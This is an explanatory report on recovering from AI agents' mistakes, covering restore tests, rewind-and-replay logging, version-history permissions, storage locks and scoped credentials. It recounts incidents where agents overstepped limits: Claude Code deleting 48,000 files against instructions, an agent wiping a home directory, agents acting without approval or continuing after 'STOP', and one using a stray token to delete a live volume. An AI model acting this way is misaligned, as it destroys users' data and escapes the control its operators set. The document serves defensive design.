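The SQLite results include a restore that returns the database exactly to its original state but deletes work done after the agent's change. An agent creates a table, someone adds a row to it, and the undo procedure drops the table along with the new row. A program that checked the restore only against the original state would report success.

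Undoing a change to existing rows can be safer because the database can check a value and replace it in the same command. If an agent has changed a price from £90 to £9, the undo command can be "set the price to £90 where it is still £9". In the experiment, such a command restored the old value and kept a later edit to another row. When someone had changed the same row again, the command matched no rows and left the newer value in place.

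Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims about undo, so the results don't measure how often recovery fails in practice. One failure disproves a claim that a command always restores the prior state, so the merge result counts against the registry's "restorable" label for commits. The successes are weaker evidence because they come from small, invented files and databases, and the researchers didn't test crashes, permission changes or two people writing at once.

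### Two tests of a good restore

Edwards and Petricek (2025), in *Baseline*, a research system for versioned data, define the undoing of a past operation by what "would have happened" if it had never occurred and all the later ones had. Two tests follow from this definition:

1. **Removal:** the harmful change and its effects are gone.
2. **Preservation:** later legitimate work is still there.

Dropping the SQLite table passes the removal test but fails the preservation test, and a guard that refuses to act does the reverse. When someone had made a later edit to a file, only the merge passed both tests, and only if that edit was in a separate paragraph.

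*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applied both tests to 300 tasks in which an agent changed its own setup, such as its settings, prompts or tools, and a legitimate change followed. The researchers then tried to undo only the agent's change. They also required the restore to change nothing else.

| Method | Later change in a different part | Later change in the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a full copy | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
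| Restore only the affected parts | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| Run a recovery program written by a language model | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

The zeros follow from the test's design, since restoring a full copy from before both changes always removes the later one. The drop from 300 to 159 is more informative and probably reflects the size of the saved unit. If that unit is a whole list, restoring it also removes any item someone added later. The model-written programs never succeeded where the simpler copy of the affected parts had failed. That copy also took less space, averaging 178 bytes, compared with 1,165 for a full copy. These setups are tiny compared with a shared document, but the result suggests trying to restore only the affected parts before asking a model to write the repair.

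### Rewind, repair and replay

A merge can't recover data that the mistake kept out of the system. Suppose the operator of a mail server installs a faulty spam filter at 09:00 and discovers at 15:00 that it has been discarding real messages. Restoring the server to its 09:00 state removes the filter, but it also removes the messages that got through after 09:00 and doesn't bring back the discarded ones.

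Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built an e-mail store that could recover from this. A program in front of the mail server recorded every incoming message and every user's action before the server processed it. Recovery had three steps:

1. **Rewind:** restore the server's entire disk to its state before the fault.
2. **Repair:** fix the cause, here the spam filter. The operator can change anything, including the mail software itself.
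3. **Replay:** run the recorded deliveries and user actions again on the repaired server.

Replaying the log through a good filter recovers messages that the bad filter discarded. Point-in-time recovery of a database also replays a log, but it stops at the chosen moment, so it drops all later changes.

For replay to work, the log has to record what users meant to do, independently of how the server stored the result. "Delete the twelfth message" could delete the wrong one after a repair, because recovered messages may have changed the numbering. Brown and Patterson therefore gave each message and folder a permanent identifier and used it in the log to specify which message to delete. This avoids the error in the Git reset, which identified a commit by its position.

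Replay can also change what people have already seen. A message that someone read at noon may disappear because the repaired filter removes it. The system keeps a short fingerprint of what it showed each user and compares it with the result during replay. If a message has disappeared or changed, the system puts a note in the user's mailbox explaining why. It ignores new messages and changes in message order, because e-mail programs typically sort messages, which hides these differences.

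Users' later decisions are harder to handle. For example, a user may have deleted a message because of what it said, and the repair may have changed its text. The system can't determine whether the user would still want to delete it, so it cancels the deletion and notifies the user. It normally cancels only actions that would destroy or overwrite something, so users have some cleanup to do but don't lose data.

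If a sender has received a failure notice, the system doesn't deliver the original message during replay, because the sender may have sent it again or phoned instead. The system sends a provisional notice at once but typically waits four hours before sending the final one, to leave time for a repair.

Replay also makes the spacing of snapshots less important. The prototype's storage could hold only 31 snapshots, so the system took them every ten minutes, hour, day and week and thinned out the older ones. They covered up to a month, with as many as 20 in the latest day. To reach an exact moment, the system restored the nearest earlier snapshot and replayed the log from there, so wider gaps made recovery slower but no less precise.

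Brown and Patterson tested the prototype with 10,000 simulated users at peak load. Recording their actions added between 0.06 and 0.48 seconds to typical sessions, and a 120-gigabyte disk could have held about three weeks of the log. Rewinding took almost ten minutes, using a method that saved the current state first. The storage system's own restore took eight seconds, but it destroyed every later snapshot, so the operator couldn't have reversed a mistaken rewind.

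The system replayed actions only 1.3 times as fast as they had originally arrived. At that speed, half an hour of peak traffic would take about 23 minutes to replay, and a full day of it would take about 18 hours. During replay, new mail waits in a queue and users can read their mailboxes but not change them. The hardware is more than 20 years old, but the ratio still matters because if replay is barely faster than ordinary use, a fault that people discover late means a long interruption. The study measured speed and storage, and left tests with human operators for later.

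### Replay in a document shared by people and agents

Most document tools today couldn't do this for the launch plan. Suppose the colleague chooses the Grand Hotel, a second agent then emails 40 guests an invitation with the hotel's address, and someone else corrects Priya's phone number. To undo the £21,000 budget properly, the system has to keep the corrected phone number, flag the choice of hotel for review, and deal with an invitation that people have already read.

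It would first need a log that records each edit separately and identifies the paragraph or field it changed by a permanent name. Edwards and Petricek's prototype gives every field and list item such a name, so an edit still reaches the right place after someone moves the text. Agents that save a whole new file make this difficult. If an agent changes one figure and saves all four lines again, the log contains one large replacement, and the program has to compare versions to work out the real edit. Edwards and Petricek point out that you can't tell from two versions of a table whether someone moved and renamed a column or deleted it and added a new one.

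The log would also have to show which edits relied on the wrong budget. A person may have read the budget without leaving a trace, but the program that runs an agent can record everything the agent read before it wrote. Few systems keep that link between reads and edits for later repair. Most of the systems Ding and colleagues surveyed don't define which later decisions to correct after an agent acts on a bad record. When instructions change, *Revisable by Design* returns the agent to the earliest step that conflicts with the new ones. *REVISE* (2026) instead checks separately whether each piece of finished or running work is still valid, so it can keep the phone number even though that edit came after the choice of hotel.

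Replaying an agent's work is less predictable than replaying e-mail, because the model may write different text the second time. It is safer to reapply the recorded text of unaffected edits and ask the agent for new text only where the old text relied on the mistake. People should then review the new text like any other edit.

The system also needs a rule for later edits to the damaged line. Edwards and Petricek's method keeps the later edit. If a colleague has already corrected the budget to £15,000, undoing the agent's edit correctly leaves that figure in place. But if the colleague only changed "£21,000" to "£21,000 plus tax", the same rule keeps the wrong figure. A three-way merge would report a conflict in both cases, which takes someone a little time to resolve but catches the error. For budgets, contracts and other text where a wrong figure is expensive, asking a person to resolve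 the conflict is the better default.

The system has to send the result to everyone as a new edit to the current document, because colleagues and agents may hold their own copies, and deleting the 11:05 change from the shared history would leave those copies out of sync. The new edit can also include a note telling the colleague who chose the hotel that the budget is back to £12,000, so they can decide whether to move the event. Restoring the document does not notify the 40 guests, so if the venue changes, someone has to write to them again.

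## Who can restore earlier versions and who can destroy them

An earlier version helps only if someone has permission to restore it and nobody has erased it. Products usually bundle permissions into roles such as "editor" or "administrator", but an agent's access is easier to judge by looking at four permissions separately. The examples below use the launch plan.

| Power | Example | What a mistake can do |
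|---|---|---|
| Changing content | Saving a new budget | Damage the current version |
| Reading the history | Opening last week's plan | Disclose text that someone had removed on purpose |
| Restoring | Putting back the 11:00 version | Overwrite colleagues' later work |
| Erasing the history or shortening its retention | Deleting the 11:00 version, or cutting the limit from 500 versions to five | Leave nothing to restore |

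While the version history survives, someone can repair a bad edit, and usually a bad restore as well. An owner can therefore count on recovering from an agent's mistakes only if the agent cannot destroy that history. An agent that can destroy it may never do so wrongly, but recovery then depends on the judgment of the same agent that made the mistake.

Removing the permission to delete versions isn't always enough, because an agent can erase history in other ways:

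- It can save a file so often that the old versions drop out, as can happen in Drive after 100 saves.
- It can delete whatever contains the history. Wiping a Railway volume also deletes the volume's backups.
- It can restore too far back, since Railway removes every backup newer than the one it restores.
- It can find a stronger credential, like the token that PocketOS's agent found in an unrelated file.

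### How Drive and SharePoint divide the powers

According to Google, anyone who can edit a file in Drive can also access its revision history, so an agent with edit access can too. If the owner removed a salary table from a document last week, the agent may still be able to export an earlier version that contains it.

A program can permanently delete versions of an uploaded file, such as a PDF or a video, but not versions of a Google document or spreadsheet. A contract's earlier versions are therefore safer from deletion if it is a Google document than if it is an uploaded Word file. Drive won't let a program delete an uploaded file's last remaining version, but after an overwrite that version could be the agent's. Marking a version "Keep Forever" before a run exempts it from Drive's automatic clean-up, which protects it from an agent that saves too often, but a program can still delete it.

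In SharePoint, administrators set version limits for the whole organisation, and site owners can override them for their own sites and libraries. The interface does not accept limits below 100 versions or 30 days. Microsoft advises against lower limits because ordinary use could then cause data loss, but its public APIs accept them. Agents often work through APIs, so these minimums may not apply to them. Similarly, Railway's 48-hour delay once applied only to its dashboard.

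Suppose an agent with a site owner's credentials tries to free up storage by limiting a library to five versions per file. SharePoint removes about 20 of a file's oldest versions with each update, so a file with 200 versions would be down to five after ten or eleven saves. Versions removed this way bypass the recycle bin, so changing the limit does more lasting damage than deleting the same versions by hand.

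A retention policy or legal hold stops SharePoint from deleting versions that exceed the library's limits. When a scheduled clean-up finds a version under a policy or hold, it gives the version an expiry date instead of deleting it, and keeps extending that date until the policy or hold ends. A retention label alone stops users from deleting versions, but SharePoint still removes those that exceed the limit, so an agent can still get versions deleted by lowering the limit.

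Microsoft also logs changes to version limits. An alert on those entries could let an administrator raise the limit again before many files are saved again, but the log can't restore versions that have already been deleted.

### The deletion of 48,000 files

On an ordinary computer, one permission often covers all four powers. A program that can change a project's files can usually also delete the `.git` folder and the history in it.

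This made the September 2026 deletion so damaging, if the developer's account is right. He was using Claude Code to repair software that analyses past stock-option data. InternetUA reports that he had told it to copy the files, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the 11 repair jobs went well. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", the copy used for testing.

*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so Claude wrote its own to delete the old copy. That script followed the mirror's junctions (Windows folders that point elsewhere on the disk) and deleted the contents of the live project, though it left the junctions themselves. Its log recorded 55,550 deleted files, only 7,332 of them from the old mirror.

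The script took 103 seconds, or about 540 files a second. It had already finished when Claude told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something. The developer admitted he had no up-to-date copy in a remote repository, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the file history as unrecoverable. His Reddit post had already disappeared when TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covered it on 25 September.

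The developer could probably have used the local Git history to undo a bad edit, but the script deleted everything it could reach, including that history. The instruction to leave the originals alone didn't change what the script had permission to delete. A remote copy would have survived because the script worked only on folders, and the developer would have lost only the work since the last upload. But if an agent also has permission to rewrite the remote copy, a different mistake could destroy both copies.

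Restricting the script to the mirror's folder would have prevented the deletion. Antipov notes that Claude Code has a sandbox that limits which files a command can reach, but that the built-in version doesn't run on Windows without WSL2, an add-on for running Linux programs.

A backup inside the same repository can fail even when the agent makes it on purpose. In *How I recovered code that Claude lost*, a developer describes asking Claude to remove one file completely from a project's Git history. Claude first created a backup branch, which would have been a sensible precaution before an ordinary reset. But it then used `filter-repo`, which rewrote every branch, so the main and backup branches both pointed to the same damaged commit. The code had never been on GitHub. A copy of the repository in another folder would have been enough protection, since the command rewrote only the repository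 it ran in.

### Locks on stored files

Cloud providers can refuse to erase a version even when someone with full access requests it. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes a write-once lock for S3 that works only in buckets with versioning on. In "compliance mode", nobody, including the root user (the login with full control of the account), can delete or overwrite a locked version before a set date, or move that date earlier.

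Suppose an agent with full access tries to empty a bucket of locked exports. If it asks S3 to delete a specific version, S3 rejects the request. If it sends plain delete requests, S3 reports success but only adds delete markers, and the locked versions remain stored. The agent will probably tell its user that the files are gone. The lock prevents data loss, but it doesn't prevent an outage, because programs that need the files will stop finding them.

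"Governance mode" is weaker because users with a special permission can delete a locked version by adding a particular header to the request. The S3 website adds this header by default, so an agent working through an administrator's browser could delete locked versions without any extra step. An agent on the command line would have to add the header itself.

A lock can also expire before anyone needs it. If an S3 bucket has a default lock of 30 days, the lock on each version starts when that version is created. A contract uploaded in March loses its protection in April, and in December an agent with permission to delete versions can permanently erase it. Dropbox's recovery window seems to leave old files exposed in the same way. S3's "variable retention" avoids the problem by keeping a version locked until someone releases a hold, then starting the countdown. If the countdown is 30 days and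 an agent releases the hold by mistake, the owner still has 30 days to notice.

Another option is to require a code from a physical device or an app before anyone can permanently delete a version or turn versioning off. According to AWS's *Configuring MFA delete*, only the root user can enable this, and AWS's *Deleting an object from an MFA delete-enabled bucket* states that only the root user can then make those deletions. An agent with an ordinary access key therefore can't erase old versions, even if its clean-up script goes wrong. It can still overwrite current files, and the code doesn't protect old versions if the root user enters it at the agent's request.

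This protection can't be combined with S3's rules for deleting old versions automatically. So if an agent saved a 200-megabyte file every hour, the versions would take up about 1.75 terabytes after a year unless someone deleted them by hand.

### Separate accounts and narrower credentials

A lock protects backups from deletion, but the owner also has to be able to reach them. If an agent or an intruder changes passwords and permissions in the main account, the owner may be unable to get to backups that are still intact.

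AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault* describes a store for backup copies that is always locked in compliance mode and can be shared with a second account. Users of the second account can view and restore the backups but can't copy them. This comes close to giving them the second and third powers without the fourth. The vault keeps each copy for at least seven days. It doesn't accept backups from every AWS service, so an owner should check before relying on it.

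The owner can also let a group decide whether to share the vault. AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* explains how a team of trusted people can approve access from a separately created recovery account. Someone in the recovery account names the vault and asks for access, and AWS shares it automatically once enough of the team approve. The restore can then begin in the recovery account while the main account is still unavailable.

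These vaults would protect backups from an agent that deleted a whole project and every backup it could find. They wouldn't help with damage that nobody noticed before the backup ran. AWS also deletes a closed account's backups after 90 days, even from a locked vault. A copy that belongs to a different account or is held by a different provider would survive the closure.

Narrower credentials work earlier, by making the provider refuse the destructive request. PocketOS's agent was working in staging when it deleted the live volume, and Railway would have rejected the call if the agent's token had been limited to staging. An expiry date could also have helped, by disabling the token once PocketOS finished setting up its domains, before the agent found it. AWS lets bucket owners require temporary credentials that someone must create with an authentication code, so a person could approve one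 session of work without leaving a permanent key on the disk.

Limiting a credential to one project and a short period doesn't prevent mistakes within that project and period. Grigorev's agent deleted resources in a setup it was supposed to change. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so even a credential that lasts an hour leaves time for 400 such deletions. The credential also needs to exclude permission to delete backups.

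### Convenience, cost and the duty to erase

People want agents to clean up after themselves, and agents can usually do this without the fourth power, because most cleanup doesn't require immediate erasure. An agent that creates ten test databases a day can mark them for deletion, and a program that it can't change can erase them a week later, so no person has to delete them all. Where everything is disposable, such as in a test environment with invented customers, the agent can have all four powers, provided that none of its credentials or folders lead to anything real, as the junctions did in the disposable mirror that Claude rebuilt.

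Storage costs may justify deleting old versions, but the agent doesn't need permission to delete them, because the owner can set a rule that does it automatically. The agent can still run up a bill by saving too often. Saving a 200-megabyte file every ten seconds would add 1.7 terabytes a day. Limiting how often the agent can save is safer than letting it erase versions.

Locks can also make a costly mistake permanent. In *Job retention "Forever" in Compliance vault lock*, an AWS customer asks how to delete a backup with indefinite retention that they accidentally put into a locked vault. The reply was that nobody could, including AWS. Vault owners should be able to prevent this by setting a maximum retention period before the lock takes effect, so that backup jobs with longer retention periods fail.

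An agent could easily lock a vault in the wrong mode. On AWS's command line, a lock created with the option `--changeable-for-days` is in compliance mode, and a lock created without it is in the weaker governance mode. The option sets how long the owner has before the lock becomes permanent, although its name suggests flexibility. If an agent creates such a lock at 16:00 on Friday with the minimum of three days, the owner has until 16:00 on Monday to remove it. Agents should therefore have no permission to create locks, even though a lock deletes nothing.

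Restricting who can destroy earlier versions is hardest when those versions contain personal data. Under EU data protection law, people can in many cases require a company to erase data about them, and the company normally has a month to respond. If the company has locked its customer records in S3 for a year, it can't erase one customer's data early without deleting its whole AWS account. Ordinary version history can also make erasure difficult. Because programs can't delete single versions of a Google document, removing a phone number from its history probably means copying the current text to a new document and deleting the old one.

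Somebody in the company therefore needs the power to erase data, but it doesn't have to be the agent. The agent can list a customer's records, and a simple program can delete them after a person has checked the list. Locks on personal data should also be short. If the company promptly erases a record from its live database and locks its backups for no more than 30 days, the last copy can expire about a month later.

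Restoring a backup can also undo an erasure. If a customer's data was deleted in June and an agent restores a backup from May, the customer's data returns to the database. The company needs a list of completed erasures, kept apart from the backups, so that it can repeat them after every restore. The list needs only an identifier for each customer and shouldn't contain the erased data.

Some systems encrypt each customer's records with a separate key, so that destroying the key makes every copy unreadable, including locked ones. This allows records to be erased despite the locks, but it gives the fourth power to anyone who can delete keys. An agent that deleted the wrong key would destroy a customer's records in the live database and all the backups at once.

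### Whether agents should run restores

Speed is the main reason to let agents perform restores. In the earlier example of a folder that gets 60 good edits an hour, a restore three hours after the mistake removed about 210 of them. A restore after five minutes would remove about 35. An agent can also write the script that restores 300 files, and it is often the first to detect that something has gone wrong.

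Some evidence suggests that agents that recover from their errors do better. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 recorded runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they recovered from every error, compared with 20.6% where they recovered from none. Recovery may not have caused the difference, since an easy task makes both recovery and success more likely. Surprisingly, where agents recovered from only some errors, they completed the task in 18.0% of runs, slightly less often than where they recovered from none. Restoring 200 of 300 damaged files may likewise leave an agent little better off, particularly if the agent carries on as though all 300 were sound.

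An agent trying to correct a mistake may make a second, perhaps worse one. In August 2026, an agent wiped a user's home directory after the user asked Claude Opus 5 for a backup. By the user's account, the agent thought it had put the backup in the wrong place and set out to remove it. Tom's Hardware suggests that it expected a Windows path beginning `C:\Users\` and didn't recognise `/c/Users/`, which is the same location as written in a Unix-style shell. The backup may therefore have been in the right place, and misplacing it would have been harmless anyway.

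*Bug Report*, a post on Cursor's forum, describes a similar failure with Git. The agent changed several files without asking for approval, then tried to undo the changes with `git checkout`. It didn't check for uncommitted changes first, so the command could overwrite the user's own edits to those files as well as the agent's. Gemini CLI had done much the same after its user typed "STOP".

In both cases the agent was wrong about the current state and used a command that didn't save it. Restores that keep what they replace are much safer for agents to run. SharePoint adds the old text as a new version, while Airtable and RDS restore to a separate base or database. If an agent picks the wrong version in one of these products, someone can still go back. Before replacing a shared file, the program should also check whether anyone has edited it since the mistake, like the guard that Waghmare and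 Sufi tested. If someone has, the program should ask a person what to do. A person should run any restore that discards the current state or deletes newer backups, because that amounts to using the fourth power.

It also helps if the agent isn't responsible for its own undo record. In *L3M* (2026), the program that runs the agent saves a file's old contents before each write by a file tool and groups each turn's copies into one Git commit. The agent can't forget this step or choose to skip it. L3M also uses the kinds of access a tool has to determine how far its effects can be undone. A tool's maker may declare it less reversible than that, but if they declare it more reversible, the system won't start. STRATUS divides the roles similarly, with a separate undo component.

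Even a well-chosen restore can go wrong if the agent doesn't receive a reply. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that retrying after an uncertain response can repeat an action that had already worked, and recommends checking with the service before trying again. A repeated restore in Airtable would only create a spare base, but in a tool that overwrites the current file, it could erase whatever a colleague had added since the first restore.

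The same paper points out that an agent returned to an earlier state can conflict with others working alongside it. If one agent restores the launch plan to 11:00, a second agent may still have the 11:10 text in its context and save it over the restored version. Whoever runs the agents should pause the other agents before a restore and have them read the restored plan before they write to it again.
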